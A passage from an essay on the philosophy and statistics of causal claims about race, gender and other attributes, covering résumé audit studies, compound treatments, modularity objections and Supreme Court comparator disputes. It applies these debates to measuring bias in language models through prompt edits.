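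VanderWeele thinks his definition roughly matches Pearl's do-operator, as long as X = x is specific enough to entail one distribution of outcomes. Pearl agrees that the two are compatible in general but rejects the example of the town. He writes that the do-operator holds the wind and the other factors at their current state and changes only the temperature. This makes the contrast definite, but someone asking about a cooler town may have had a different contrast in mind.

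The two sides agree on more than their language suggests. Pearl concedes that practical interventions "tend indeed to have side effects", and that a partly specified action, such as "paint the wall red or blue", yields a range of values unless one adds further assumptions. Hernán and Robins say nearly the same about Zeus. They concede that precision is a matter of degree, and that data on obesity can still help predict who will die even when the data don't support a causal claim. The remaining disagreement is mostly over whether "the effect of obesity" describes a biological quantity or is an unfinished description of a policy. Pearl's biological reading is at least possible for obesity, since bodies contain fat tissue and organs respond to it. Dong objects that Pearl treats race in the same way. People disagree about what race consists of, so they would also disagree about which variables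 a minimal change of race should alter.

### Averaging over versions

Write Y(x, k) for the outcome when X gets the value x through version k. *Treatment variation irrelevance* is the assumption that, for every unit,

Y(x, k) = Y(x, k′) for all versions k and k′

If this assumption holds, researchers don't need to specify which version they used. It requires more than equal average scores, because two versions could produce the same average even if one raises nurses' scores and lowers engineers' scores while the other does the reverse.

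If the assumption fails, a researcher can still define an average outcome under x:

Σₖ P(k | x) · E[Y(x, k)]

Here P(k | x) is the share of version k among the units that have X = x. VanderWeele explains that, under certain assumptions, an ordinary estimate of an ambiguous treatment's effect is a weighted average of this kind, with weights that reflect how often each version arises naturally. In the original cholesterol example, 12 percent of the population have high HDL with low LDL, and 32 percent have low HDL with high LDL. Among people with medium total cholesterol, the weights are therefore 3/11 and 8/11, and the average risk is

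3/11 × 0.1 + 8/11 × 0.8 ≈ 0.61

This figure is right for people who have medium total cholesterol now. It is of little use for predicting the effect of a new drug, which would put its own weights on the different ways of reaching that level.

The formula also requires that the version a unit gets be unrelated to how that unit would respond. The two surgical trials could have had the same proportion of experienced surgeons and still had different death rates if those surgeons were given the riskiest patients in only one trial. An evaluator of a language model can easily meet this requirement by assigning versions to prompts at random or by running every version on every prompt.

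Yang, Levy and colleagues (2026) apply these ideas to prompts in *Compared to What?*. An evaluator can change a patient's gender in a medical question by swapping the pronouns or by stating the gender outright, and either edit also changes the vocabulary and statistics of the text. They conclude that every such edit is a *compound treatment*, one that changes other things along with the variable of interest. The edit is well defined as a replacement of tokens, but ambiguous when described as a change of gender.

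They list three remedies, which they credit to a 2013 paper by VanderWeele and Hernán:

1. Specify the treatment further, until the remaining versions all have the same effect.
2. Vary the version systematically and show that the effect is stable.
3. Report an average over versions, and state the conditions under which it is meaningful.

VanderWeele and Hernán also cover effects averaged over a distribution of versions that the researcher fixes in advance, rather than the one that occurs naturally.

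The result of an evaluation can depend heavily on that distribution. In an invented example, a model scores job applications from 1 to 10. An evaluator marks the applicant as a woman in three ways and compares each score with that of the same application without any sign of gender.

| How the application marks the applicant as a woman | Change in score | Equal weights | Mostly names | Mostly form fields |
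|---|---|---|---|---|
| A woman's first name | −0.30 | 1/3 | 0.6 | 0.1 |
| "She" and "her" in a reference letter | −0.10 | 1/3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| A line reading "Gender: female" | +0.40 | 1/3 | 0.1 | 0.6 |
| **Weighted average** | | **0** | **−0.17** | **+0.18** |

For the "mostly names" column, the calculation is 0.6 × (−0.30) + 0.3 × (−0.10) + 0.1 × 0.40 = −0.17. All three averages are correct, each for a different mix of applications. The relevant average is −0.17 for a firm whose applicants mostly reveal their gender through their names, and +0.18 for a firm whose application form has a field for gender.

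An equal-weight average depends on how the evaluator happened to divide up the versions, so equal weights aren't a neutral choice. Suppose she adds two more first names, each of which also lowers the score by 0.30. The average over the five versions drops from 0 to −0.12, although the model hasn't changed. If she published only the original average of 0, readers would probably conclude that gender doesn't affect the score, even though every version changed it.

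The second remedy fails in this example because the three changes don't all have the same sign. Had they all been close to −0.20, the evaluator could have said with some confidence that marking the applicant as a woman lowers the score by about that much, though a fourth version might still have given a different result. The first remedy gives a claim such as "adding the line 'Gender: female' raises the score by 0.40". That claim is exact, but it covers only one line of text, which might also affect the score because it would look odd in many job applications. The best report would probably give the three separate changes first, and then an average with its weights and the reason for choosing them. If the comparison is with men instead of with unmarked applications, the different ways of marking an applicant as a man need weights too.

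Yang and colleagues use a form of the third remedy by checking whether the targeted edit changes answers more than a harmless paraphrase does. They acknowledge that their tests measure an average effect over the wordings they used, not the effect of the underlying variable.

### When the input is only tokens

Pearl's defense of treating obesity as a cause relies on the body containing something that organs respond to. A language model computes its answer from a sequence of tokens and some random draws. None of these inputs is a gender variable, so do(gender = woman) has no equation to replace.

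The defense works very well for the tokens themselves. Pearl illustrates it with a group of people who watch a leader and step to the right whenever he raises his right hand. The leader normally decides whether to raise it by reading a thermometer and a barometer. If someone whispers to him to ignore the thermometer and raise his right hand, the group still steps to the right, because they respond to the hand and not to his reason for raising it. Similarly, a model assigns the same probabilities to its possible answers whether an applicant, a script or an auditor put the word "she" in the prompt. The effect of one string of tokens relative to another is therefore manipulation-neutral in Pearl's sense.

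Hernán and Robins touch on this problem when they discuss employers who choose whom to interview after looking at a résumé and a photograph. If the question is how obesity affects those choices, the treatment is "obesity as perceived by the employer", and it may not matter how the applicant became obese. Similarly, a model that reads applications receives only the text, so the different ways the applicant's history could have gone don't matter. But different photographs can show the same obesity, and different phrases can convey the same gender, so the treatment still has multiple versions. The employer presumably forms an impression of the applicant's weight, which different photographs could produce equally well. A claim about gender needs more than edits to the prompt, because they can't show on their own whether the model has an internal state that plays the same role.

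Still, the lack of an input called gender is not fatal. A single molecule has no pressure either. Pressure summarizes the motion of a great many molecules, and it works as a cause because the size of a balloon depends on those motions almost entirely through the pressure. The gender that a prompt conveys could be a summary of the same kind. Let g(prompt) be the gender that a competent reader would infer. Its effect is determinate if the model's answer has the form

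answer = r(g(prompt), the rest of the prompt, random draws)

so that the particular cue makes no further difference. This is the revised cholesterol example again, in which heart disease depends on HDL and LDL only through their total. An evaluator can test it by replacing one cue with another that conveys the same gender and checking whether the distribution of answers stays the same. In the invented example it does not, and "the effect of gender on the score" is as ambiguous there as the effect of total cholesterol was in the original numbers.

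The test can give a different result for another output of the same model. Suppose the model also writes a reply to each applicant's referee, and any of the three cues leads it to call the applicant "she". Then the conveyed gender has a determinate effect on the pronoun in the reply, even though it has no determinate effect on the score.

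## Choosing what to vary in place of the attribute

Nobody can assign an applicant's race, so discrimination researchers have looked for something else to treat as the cause. An experiment must be able to vary it, and the result must still be a finding about race. Greiner and Rubin (2011), in *Causal Effects of Perceived Immutable Characteristics*, replace race with a decision-maker's perception of it. Sen and Wasow (2016), in *Race as a 'Bundle of Sticks'*, divide race into elements and vary one of them. Weinberger holds that a résumé study varies a *signal* of race, a feature such as a name that conveys information about race to the decision-maker.

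| What varies | Unit | What a name swap on a résumé measures |
|---|---|---|
| The employer's perception of race | One applicant, as one employer sees her | The effect of perceiving her as Black and not White, if the names produce those perceptions |
| One element of race, here the name | One employer's decision on one résumé | The effect of that element |
| A signal of race, here the name | One employer's decision on one résumé | The effect of race, so far as it reaches the employer through the signal |

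### Perceived race

An employer's belief about race, unlike an applicant's race, can differ from one file to the next. Greiner and Rubin's proposal also addresses *posttreatment bias*, the error of holding fixed something the treatment influenced. If race takes effect from birth, schooling and work history come after the treatment, and comparing only applicants with equal schooling removes part of the effect. But if the treatment occurs when the employer first perceives the applicant's race, the applicant's schooling came earlier, and researchers can safely hold it fixed.

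This requires a particular decision-maker. Greiner (2006), in *Causation and Manipulation, V*, gives the jury in a capital trial and a firm accused of discrimination as examples that qualify. "The public" and "the set of all employers in the United States" don't qualify, because such a group has no moment at which it first perceives someone. He concludes that the effect of a candidate's race on an election can't be estimated this way.

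The choice of moment is also partly a moral one. Greiner writes in a 2007 blog post, *Timing Is Everything*, that the approach works well only if we are willing to excuse the decision-maker for whatever happened earlier. The law typically excuses employers in this way, since it doesn't hold them responsible for the schools that failed their applicants. We may be less willing to excuse a university that spends less on women's teams because its female students show less interest in sports. Stereotypes probably shaped that interest, and we might want the university to counteract them. An analyst who held interest fixed would be excusing the university from doing so.

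However, a résumé study assigns names, and some employers may not infer the intended race from them. In the Boston and Chicago experiment, the callback gap was 3.2 percentage points. Suppose, to use an invented figure, that swapping the names changed the perceived race for only 80 percent of employers and did not affect callbacks in any other way. The effect of perceived race on those employers' callbacks would be 3.2 / 0.8 = 4 percentage points. The calculation fails if the name also affects callbacks in another way, for instance by suggesting that the applicant is poor.

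### One element of race

Sen and Wasow reject the idea that race is a single unchangeable essence. They propose two kinds of study. In the first, researchers expose people to a racial cue and measure the response. In the second, they use differences within a racial group to measure the effect of an element of race that can change. A résumé study of the second kind might put Lakisha Washington's name on every copy and vary only the neighborhood in her address. It would measure how much the neighborhood matters for an applicant with that name, without comparing her with Emily Walsh.

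Weinberger objects that the proposal doesn't explain why varying a particular element tests the effect of race, and in the 2021 version of his article he calls the bundle "an idle wheel". Changing Emily Walsh to Anne Walsh also varies the name, but nobody would call the result an effect of race. Bertrand and Mullainathan chose their names to vary the racial information that employers received. Weinberger therefore regards a name as a proxy for race, distinct from race itself.

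The criticism seems right about the metaphor. It is weaker against Sen and Wasow's first kind of study, because a racial cue is very close to what Weinberger calls a signal. Weinberger acknowledges that Sen and Wasow themselves use the word "proxy" when discussing résumé studies.

### Signals and the broken link

Weinberger describes the signal approach with three variables: a category C (race), a signal S (the name) and an outcome Y (the callback). Outside the experiment, S reliably tracks C. The researcher sets S to the value it would have if the applicant were Black, then to the value it would have if she were White, and compares the resulting values of Y.

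Assigning names at random breaks the usual link between name and race, so the name on a résumé contains no information about the applicant. An employer who knew this would have no reason to infer the applicant's race from the name. But the study tests for racial discrimination only because employers treat the name as informative.

Weinberger answers that the signal has to be reliable outside the experiment, and that breaking its link to the attribute within the experiment doesn't undermine that reliability. He compares the case to the art market. Nobody can turn a forgery into an original to find out how authenticity affects the price, but a researcher could list an original as a forgery and see what buyers offer. The listing would be false but still informative, because the painting would have that listing if it really were a forgery. Likewise, the name Lakisha on an invented résumé is one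 that a Black applicant might plausibly have.

The approach also covers studies that don't change anyone's apparent race. Grogger and Ridgeway (2006) compared racial disparities in police traffic stops by day and by night, assuming that officers can't identify a driver's race in the dark. On Weinberger's reading, daylight transmits the signal and darkness blocks it, so a larger disparity by day is evidence that officers take race into account.

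Weinberger has two objections to the perception proposal. The first is that it raises questions a résumé study doesn't need to answer, such as how many people sat on the hiring committee and when each of them noticed the name. The second is that it doesn't work in models where race affects hiring both through earlier discrimination, which may have denied an applicant qualifications, and through the employer's reaction to her race. This employer's perception of her race can't explain why she lacks a degree, so it can't replace race in the part of the model that represents earlier discrimination.

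The second complaint does little to weaken Greiner and Rubin's proposal, because they deliberately exclude what happened before the employer saw the file. The first is fair, but Weinberger also has to assume that employers take the name as a sign of race, which is itself a claim about what they perceive. For a résumé study, the two proposals differ mainly in which variable the researcher claims to have set.

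Scholars disagree about whether an effect of perceived race counts as racial discrimination when the perception is mistaken. Suppose an employer rejects a White applicant because he thinks the applicant is Black. Perceived race clearly affects the decision, but Weinberger defends a view on which this is not racial discrimination, because the perception has to be accurate. He admits that this view may be controversial. The legal scholars Onwuachi-Willig and Barnes hold that people can suffer racial discrimination whatever group they actually belong to.

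### Whether the rest of the file stays the same

All of these approaches to the name swap leave the rest of the résumé unchanged. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2024), in *What Is Perceived When Race Is Perceived and Why It Matters*, question what this achieves. They argue that perceiving someone's race brings with it beliefs, associations and stereotypes through which the reader interprets everything else, so the perception of race can't be separated from the perception of the person's school, record or conduct.

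They illustrate this with an invented society that believes in witches. An anthropologist shows people a woman who moves her lips and waves a small stick. In one version the woman has warts and a pointed hat, and in the other she has neither. The anthropologist might think the two versions vary the woman's status and keep her action the same. But the audience may see a witch casting a spell in one version and a woman talking to herself in the other.

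Their main example is a prosecutor who reads the files of two arrestees, one Black and one White, neither of whom has been arrested before. If the prosecutor believes that Black people face a higher lifetime risk of arrest, he will find the Black arrestee's clean record surprising but not the White arrestee's. Similarly, if both arrests took place in Brownsville, a low-income and largely Black neighborhood of Brooklyn, he will find the location surprising only for the White arrestee. Matching the files therefore makes the arrestees differ in how well they fit the prosecutor's expectations.

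The usual formula for the effect of perceived race is

E[Y(b, x) − Y(w, x)]

where b and w stand for perceiving the person as Black or White, and x for the perceived features that supposedly have nothing to do with race. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann object that the two cases don't share an x. They replace it with a combined variable whose values, bx and wx, describe the whole person as the prosecutor perceives her. They also reject the common description of race as "interacting" with the record. By analogy, they say, reading the word "effect" is not a matter of reading "e" interacting with reading "ffect".

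The psychological evidence that they cite points in both directions, from race to other perceptions and back:

- A theoretical article by Kunda and Thagard (1996) is their source for the finding that people tend to interpret a push as violent when they take the person pushing to be Black, and less often when they take him to be White.
- Freeman and colleagues (2011) found that people were more likely to categorize someone as White if he wore high-status clothing, and as Black if he wore low-status clothing.
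- Eberhardt and colleagues (2004) wrote that social groups can activate concepts and that concepts can activate social groups. They suggested that this two-way influence directs attention to what seems relevant in a situation.

This supports the claim that perceived race influences how people interpret conduct. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann go further and conclude that the two perceptions often partly constitute each other. The finding about the push doesn't establish that. It comes from comparing reactions to the same behavior under different perceived races, much as a résumé study does, and it fits equally well with the view that one perception causes the other. If other details can change the race people perceive, as in the clothing result, a name may convey race more strongly on one résumé than on another, so researchers should test perceptions of complete résumés as well as names alone.

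### Greiner's reply

Willborn and Paetzold had raised an earlier form of the objection, pointing out that an employer may value education differently after learning an applicant's race or gender. Greiner (2010), in *Not All Statistics Are Created Equal*, replied by separating the years of education from the value the employer places on them. Applicants finish those years before the employer sees them, so researchers should hold the years fixed. The employer assigns the value afterward, and this is one of the ways discrimination works. Holding the value fixed would be like controlling for lung cancer in a study of whether smoking kills, which would make smoking look less deadly than it is. Greiner applies the same reasoning to the Boston and Chicago experiment.

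Much of the disagreement therefore comes from what x stands for. For Greiner, it is what the résumé lists, which is identical in both conditions. For Hu and Kohler-Hausmann, it is what the reader perceives. To show both, let v(name, x) be the reader's assessment of the listed qualifications x, and let the response be h(name, v(name, x)). A name swap measures

h(Lakisha, v(Lakisha, x)) − h(Emily, v(Emily, x))

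This total includes any change in the assessment. Isolating the reaction to race from the assessment of everything else would require a different quantity:

h(Lakisha, v(Emily, x)) − h(Emily, v(Emily, x))

Here the employer responds to Lakisha's name while assessing her qualifications as though they were Emily's. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann give good reasons to doubt that a human reader could do this. Their argument doesn't apply to the total effect of the name.

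Weinberger also replies to a similar criticism of the perception proposal. He argues that a researcher can vary a signal of race without assuming that race consists of its signals or that perceptions of race are simple. Mossé and colleagues use a two-level causal model to answer a separate objection, that race lacks modularity. Even if their answer succeeds, the question about the reader's perceptions would remain.

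Hu and Kohler-Hausmann want researchers who test for discrimination to state what they think race is and which similarities entitle people to equal treatment. They don't claim that such testing is impossible. Suppose prosecutors charge White arrestees more often than Black arrestees with the same number of prior arrests. Whether this is discrimination against White people depends on whether prosecutors may take into account that discriminatory policing can add to a Black person's arrests, and researchers can't settle that with an estimate. Weinberger agrees with much of this, since he says it takes a moral assumption to excuse an employer who relies on qualifications that earlier discrimination has affected.

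### Applying the proposals to a language model

Using a language model removes several of these difficulties. A single frozen model fully meets Greiner's requirement for a specific decision-maker, and nobody has to find out who read the file or when. If x is everything in the prompt except the name, x is identical in both runs. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann's objection doesn't apply to this comparison of texts, but it does apply if the evaluator says that the model considered two applicants who were identical except for race.

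The name may still change how the model uses the rest of the résumé, and evaluators can measure this directly. For example, they could have a model score a résumé from 1 to 10, with and without the line "Led a team of eight".

| Name | Without the line | With the line | Value of the line |
|---|---|---|---|
| Emily Walsh | 5 | 7 | 2 |
| Lakisha Washington | 5 | 6 | 1 |

The name makes a difference of one point on the complete résumé and no difference when the line is removed. The model gives Lakisha half as much credit for the same experience, which accounts for the whole gap in this example. Bertrand and Mullainathan reported a similar pattern with human readers, whose callbacks responded more to résumé quality under White-sounding names than under African-American-sounding ones.

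Under the *perception* proposal, the missing point is part of the effect if it results from the race the model infers, but a contaminant if it results from something else the name suggests. Greiner mentions the second possibility in a footnote and sets it aside. The proposal also needs a counterpart to perception inside the model. Keita and colleagues showed that models can often name the intended group when asked, but a model might still not use that information when it scores a résumé.

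Greiner's rule about timing applies to the many hiring tools in which a model first writes an assessment of the candidate and then turns it into a score. The assessment comes after the name, so it corresponds to lung cancer in his analogy. An evaluator who pasted Emily's assessment into Lakisha's run to keep everything else equal would hide any discrimination in how the model wrote the assessments.

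The evaluator can also choose where the name appears. In most language models, the computation at each token depends only on that token and earlier ones, so if the name comes after the résumé, the model's internal states for the résumé are the same under both names. The model can still give the experience less weight under one name when it produces the score. But a score gap between the names that appeared only with the name at the top would suggest that the order affects how the model processes the qualifications.

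On the *bundle* proposal, the answer depends on which element the evaluator chose, and the image of a bundle gives no rule for choosing. If the element is the name, its effect includes everything that follows from changing it, including the missing point. If the evaluator wants the effect of apparent ancestry and counts apparent social class as a separate element, then credit lost because the name suggests poverty contaminates the measurement.

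On the *signal* proposal, the missing point counts as part of the effect of race if the model gives less credit because of what the name conveys about race. The applicant's qualifications haven't changed, so they can't explain the difference. If the name lowers the score by suggesting class, the point shouldn't count toward the effect of race, but Weinberger concedes that his approach has no way to separate race from class. The approach does suggest a partial check, similar to the test with gender cues. The evaluator can replace the name with another cue that conveys the same race but has different class associations. If the gap disappears, the evaluator has less reason to attribute it to race.

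Hu and Kohler-Hausmann would probably regard the lower credit as part of perceiving the applicant as Black, if a model can be said to perceive. They would then ask whether the model ought to give both applicants equal credit. Most people would say it should when the credit is for leading a team. The answer is less obvious when a model uses arrest records to recommend who should get bail.

The signal approach also becomes less useful as the prompt contains more signals. Weinberger describes a play that restaged the first presidential debate of 2016 with actors of the opposite gender, who copied the candidates' words and gestures. Many people in the audience disliked the male Clinton more than they had disliked the original, and wondered why he smiled so much. This doesn't necessarily mean that Clinton's gender hadn't hurt her. People interpret a smile differently in a man and a woman, so perhaps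 the actor should have smiled less, and the same goes for any other gesture that people associate with gender. Weinberger argues that once the list of necessary changes has no clear end, asking how Clinton would have fared as a man becomes hard to distinguish from asking how society treats male and female politicians.

A short form with a name, a degree and three jobs has few signals of race, and an evaluator can check each of them. An interview transcript is much harder to check. Weinberger imagines an employer who turns down a Black candidate for telling an "inappropriate joke", and points out that whether a candidate can get away with such a joke may depend on race. If a model rejected the candidate after reading the transcript, changing only the name at the top would leave the joke and every other turn of phrase in place. The evaluator would not know which of them a White candidate would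 also have said.

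## Deciding what changes with the attribute and what stays fixed

The candidate's joke is one example of a problem that arises with every feature of a prompt. An evaluator who changes the name on a transcript or résumé must also decide whether to change the school, the neighborhood and the hobbies. Some legal scholars and philosophers argue that no such decision can isolate race, because these features are part of what race is.

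### The modularity objection

The argument starts from the view that race is *socially constructed*. Kohler-Hausmann (2019), in *Eddie Murphy and the Dangers of Counterfactual Causal Thinking*, traces American racial categories to slavery, colonization, immigration law and segregation, and denies that biology draws them. Mossé and colleagues separate two senses of the term. Race is *causally* constructed if the way people classify others shapes what members of a group are like. It is *constitutively* constructed if social facts, such as where people can find housing and work, are part of what makes someone a member. Only constitutive construction leads to the objection, which Hu and Kohler-Hausmann (2020), in *What's Sex Got to Do With Fair Machine Learning?*, direct at causal diagrams. Applied to a résumé study, it runs as follows:

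1. Causal models require modularity, so an intervention must be able to set each variable without directly setting the others.
2. A model that explains how a name swap reveals an effect of race needs one variable for race and another for the name.
3. Names, schools and neighborhoods partly make up race.
4. Changing what makes up a thing is already a change to the thing. No intervention can therefore alter race and leave all these features alone.
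5. Race and its constituents can't be variables in the same causal model, so no such model can show that the name swap measures an effect of race.

The fourth step depends on the difference between causing something and constituting it. A rock hitting a window causes it to break, and someone could have caught the rock on the way. Being crimson constitutes being red, so nobody can keep an object crimson while stopping it from being red.

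Hu and Kohler-Hausmann apply the argument to a case from the 1970s. The University of California, Berkeley admitted 44 percent of the men who applied to its graduate programs and 35 percent of the women. The gap vanished within departments, because more women applied to the competitive ones. Pearl draws one arrow from sex to admission and another through choice of department, and he treats the first as discrimination. He would measure it by holding department fixed and varying only sex. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann reply that math is "a male-y thing", and that such patterns are part of what it means socially to be a man or a woman. If equal numbers of men and women applied to study math, sex would be a somewhat different category. They see no reason to think we could learn whether Berkeley discriminated from the effect sex would have in that world.

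Matched credentials raise the same difficulty as the prosecutor's matched files. Segregation has left Black neighborhoods with worse schools on average, so an employer may value a Black applicant's high school diploma differently from a White applicant's. Kohler-Hausmann adds that a researcher can't avoid this by assigning both applicants to a mostly White school or to an integrated one, because these choices carry associations of their own.

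Like the objection about perception, this one is much weaker against the experiment itself than against the claim that two applicants differ only in race. Using Catholicism as a comparison, Hu and Kohler-Hausmann grant that a researcher could tell an employer that a candidate is Catholic but skips Sunday Mass, then observe the decision. They object that this wouldn't separate Catholicism from the Mass as social institutions. An evaluator of a hiring model doesn't need to do that. The name and university fields of a prompt are modular, since she can fill in either without changing the other.

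Mossé and colleagues report Kohler-Hausmann's worry that an experiment could change what recruiters take the name Jamal to mean by flooding a city with résumés from people called Jamal. A model with fixed weights avoids this problem, because even a million prompts don't change how it processes the name.

### Two models and a mapping

Mossé and colleagues accept that race and its constituents don't belong in one causal model, so they put them in two. They illustrate this with a bird trained to peck at red objects. In the lower-level model, the object's exact shade causes pecking, while in the higher-level model, its color does. A mapping they call an alignment assigns crimson and scarlet to red, and cyan and turquoise to blue. Modularity has to hold only within each model, and it does, because painting the object doesn't directly set whether the bird pecks, and using a treat to influence the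 bird's pecking doesn't change the paint.

The mapping is useful only if the two models give the same answers. *Cross-level agreement* is the condition that a change in a category and the matching changes in its constituents have the same effect. Let v stand for the values of the constituents, τ(v) for the category to which the mapping assigns them, and Y for the outcome. Then, for every v,

E[Y | do(v)] = E[Y | do(category = τ(v))]

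Two sets of constituents that map to the same category must therefore produce the same average outcome. This condition holds if the bird pecks at crimson and scarlet alike, and fails if it pecks only at crimson. It is close to treatment variation irrelevance, with the constituents as versions of the category, but it applies to average outcomes rather than to each unit's outcome. Total cholesterol did not meet the condition in the original example, where HDL and LDL were the constituents.

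Their account of a résumé study uses two mappings:

1. The lower-level model contains all of a person's attributes. One mapping takes some of them, such as appearance, ancestry, name and education, and assigns the person a race.
2. A second mapping keeps what appears on the résumé and discards the rest. Nothing that matters to the callback is lost, on the assumption that the résumé contains everything that affects it.
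3. Many possible people fit any one résumé. Consider the people who fit Greg's résumé and the people who fit Jamal's, which is identical apart from the name.
4. Each résumé gets the race that is most common among the people who fit it.
5. If both mappings satisfy cross-level agreement, changing the race has the same effect as changing the résumé:

P(callback | do(White)) − P(callback | do(Black)) = P(callback | do(Greg's résumé)) − P(callback | do(Jamal's résumé))

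A name swap could then measure an effect of race even though the name is part of race. This answers the modularity objection, but the answer now depends mostly on the last step. Mossé and colleagues argue that a correct theory of race should satisfy the condition at least roughly, because a large mismatch would suggest that the theory had the wrong constituents. That is a reason to expect changing all the constituents together to have the same effect as changing race, but a much weaker reason to expect this of changing the name alone. Mossé and colleagues acknowledge the difficulty and don't claim to have defended the assumption.

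The fourth step also means that a name swap may not change the résumé's race. Suppose Jamal's résumé lists a degree from Howard, a historically Black university, nine in ten people who fit the rest of the résumé are Black, and the name Greg is four times as common among the White people in this group as among the Black people. After the name changes to Greg, the odds that the applicant is Black are 9 to 4, a probability of about 69 percent. The most common race is still Black, so under this mapping the evaluator has changed a constituent of race without changing race. Mossé and colleagues mention an alternative that assigns each résumé a probability of each race, which would make the swap a partial change.

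Some people think that race consists only of appearance and ancestry. They can treat a name as a signal of race rather than a part of it, as Weinberger does, which avoids the objection. Mossé and colleagues reply that this approach must also treat schools, neighborhoods and social class as mere signals, and so rejects the view of race that motivated the objection. They also defend that view against the complaint that it would let people change race by moving house, arguing that a constituent can contribute to a person's race without being enough to determine it. An evaluator can run the experiment without settling this dispute, because the edits and the scores are the same on either view.

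### When the constituents have different effects

Mossé and colleagues give an example of how agreement between edits could fail. Changing Greg to Jamal usually changes the race a résumé suggests, and so does changing Harvard to Howard. The two edits may have quite different effects on callbacks, in which case "the effect of race" has no single value.

Exact agreement is too much to ask of any social category. It already failed among the names in the Boston and Chicago experiment, where employers responded differently to different African-American women's names. Mossé and colleagues therefore suggest a looser condition, which holds if the average effect of the constituents is very close to almost all of their individual effects. In an invented example, a model scores applications from 1 to 10:

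| Edit | Change in score |
|---|---|
| Greg to Jamal | −0.2 |
| An address in a mostly White neighborhood to one in a mostly Black neighborhood | −0.3 |
| Harvard to Howard | −1.3 |
| **Average** | **−0.6** |

None of the three edits has an effect close to the average, so the condition fails. But Harvard is also harder to get into than Howard, and the model may be responding to that difference. The evaluator could replace Harvard with a mostly White university about as selective as Howard. If this lowered the score by 1.0, only 0.3 of the drop from Harvard to Howard would be left for Howard's other differences to explain, and the three edits would roughly agree.

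Whether she should subtract the 1.0 is harder to settle, because people can accept all four scores and still disagree about it. Someone who thinks race consists partly of a group's social position may say that unequal access to selective universities is part of race, so the subtraction removes some of what she set out to measure. Someone else may say that a university's selectivity is a legitimate qualification.

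Tolbert doubts that the effects of race are uniform enough for racial categories to explain much. In terms of the two models, this means doubting that any mapping satisfies agreement across many settings. Names, addresses and schools might have similar effects when a model screens résumés, but effects that differ from one another when it assesses loans. Mossé and colleagues regard this as largely an empirical question, and they leave open whether even approximate agreement holds. The question is unusually easy to investigate for language models. An evaluator can make dozens of edits that suggest the same change of race and run them on thousands of prompts in several settings, and it would support Tolbert's view if the effects varied widely.

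### Whom the edited résumé describes

Even if different edits give the same result, the comparison may not matter. Greg's résumé may fit many fairly typical White applicants, while the same résumé under Jamal's name fits only a few unusual Black applicants, or none. Hu and Kohler-Hausmann call such counterfactuals "strange".

Mossé and colleagues rule out comparisons with an empty group, but they do not object to a comparison just because it is unusual. If an evaluator thinks that Black graduates of mostly White schools should have the same opportunities as their White classmates, then a résumé from such a school is the right one to use, even if it fits few people. That choice depends on a moral judgment about who deserves similar treatment, and the evaluation is only as persuasive as that judgment.

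Showing that a model does not discriminate takes more evidence than showing that it does. Testing a single résumé can reveal a gap, but if there is no gap, the result covers only the kind of applicant that résumé describes. The model might treat Black and White graduates of Harvard alike and still mark down graduates of Howard. To rule out discrimination, the evaluator would have to test every comparison that matters morally. Mossé and colleagues add practical obstacles, which they credit to Arvind Narayanan. A test may be too small to detect slight differences that add up over a career, and a résumé study can't detect discrimination at the interview.

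### Two comparators for one employee

US employment law shows how much can depend on what stays fixed. In *Bostock v. Clayton County, Georgia* (2020), the Supreme Court had to decide whether the federal law against firing someone because of sex also protects gay and transgender employees. In one of the three cases it decided together, the county had fired Gerald Bostock, a child welfare advocate, soon after he joined a gay softball league. Justice Gorsuch, writing for the majority, said the legal test was "to change one thing at a time and see if the outcome changes."

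He imagined two employees who are both attracted to men and are otherwise identical, except that one is a man and the other a woman. An employer who fires only the man has fired him for something that he accepts in a woman, so sex is a cause of the decision. Justice Alito answered in dissent that this example "loads the dice", because the two employees also differ in sexual orientation. He added two more employees:

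| Employee | Attracted to | Sexual orientation | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Man | Men | Gay | Fired |
| Woman | Men | Straight | Kept |
| Woman | Women | Gay | Fired |
| Man | Women | Straight | Kept |

The two fired employees share an orientation, which Alito took to be the employer's real motive. The employers had likewise argued that a gay man should be compared with a woman attracted to women. She would also lose her job, so on that comparison sex makes no difference.

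Sex, attraction and orientation can't vary one at a time, because any two of them determine the third. If a gay man is changed to a woman, either she is still attracted to men and is now straight, or she is still gay and is now attracted to women. An instruction to change only one thing therefore doesn't specify which comparison to make.

The table also shows how an average can hide such a rule. If the four groups are equally large, the employer fires half the men and half the women, so the average effect of sex is zero. But changing an employee's sex while holding attraction fixed changes the outcome in every row. The Court held that the law protects individuals, not groups, so an employer who fires both gay men and lesbians violates it in both cases.

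In *What Taylor Swift and Beyoncé Teach Us About Sex and Causes*, written before the decision, Dembroff, Kohler-Hausmann and Sugarman argue that each side chose its comparator based on a prior view about what is wrong. The employers held orientation fixed, and with it the employee's departure from what people expect of his sex, because they thought that firing someone for such a departure was permissible. The paper seems right about where the disagreement lies. Both sides in the Court could agree on who would keep a job in all four rows, so more evidence about the employer's behavior would not have settled which rows to compare. The test still gives a definite answer once a court says what stays fixed.

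The same dispute arose again in the Supreme Court's *United States v. Skrmetti* (2025), about a Tennessee law that bars doctors from giving minors puberty blockers or hormones to treat gender dysphoria (distress at a mismatch between sex and gender identity). The challengers argued that a boy may receive testosterone to live as a male but a girl may not. The majority held the lack of a permitted diagnosis fixed, and answered that if a transgender boy's sex changed from female to male, he would still have no diagnosis for which the law allows testosterone. The dissent held the purpose of the treatment fixed. It argued that a girl may take drugs to suppress unwanted facial hair, but if she were a boy who wanted the same drugs for the same purpose, the law would forbid them.

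The majority distinguished *Bostock* by arguing that a gay man's orientation "automatically switches to straight" when his sex changes, whereas a diagnosis doesn't automatically change. But the orientation switches only if the attraction stays fixed, so calling the switch automatic assumes a choice of comparator without justifying it. *Bostock* still governs employment. Scheck and Raines (2026) point out in *Employment Implications of the Supreme Court's Decision Impacting Transgender Athletes* that the Court's June 2026 decision on school sports left *Bostock*'s holding in place.

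This problem can arise from a single word. Suppose a model screens rental applications, and one reads "Daniel lives with his husband, Mark." Changing Daniel to Danielle and "his" to "her" makes the applicant a straight woman. Also changing Mark to Mary and "husband" to "wife" makes her a lesbian. A model that marks down same-sex couples would change its answer after the first edit but not after the second. Instead of choosing between the edits in advance, the evaluator can test all four combinations of the applicant's and partner's genders and publish the scores, so readers can make whichever comparison they prefer.

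### Marking each feature as varied or fixed

Mossé and colleagues discuss another case, in which an experimenter tests for gender discrimination by sending a man and a woman to the same job interviews. They have similar résumés, give the same answers, and both wear skirts and make-up. The experimenter might say that only gender differs, but a critic would say that dress is part of gender, so the man should have worn a suit.

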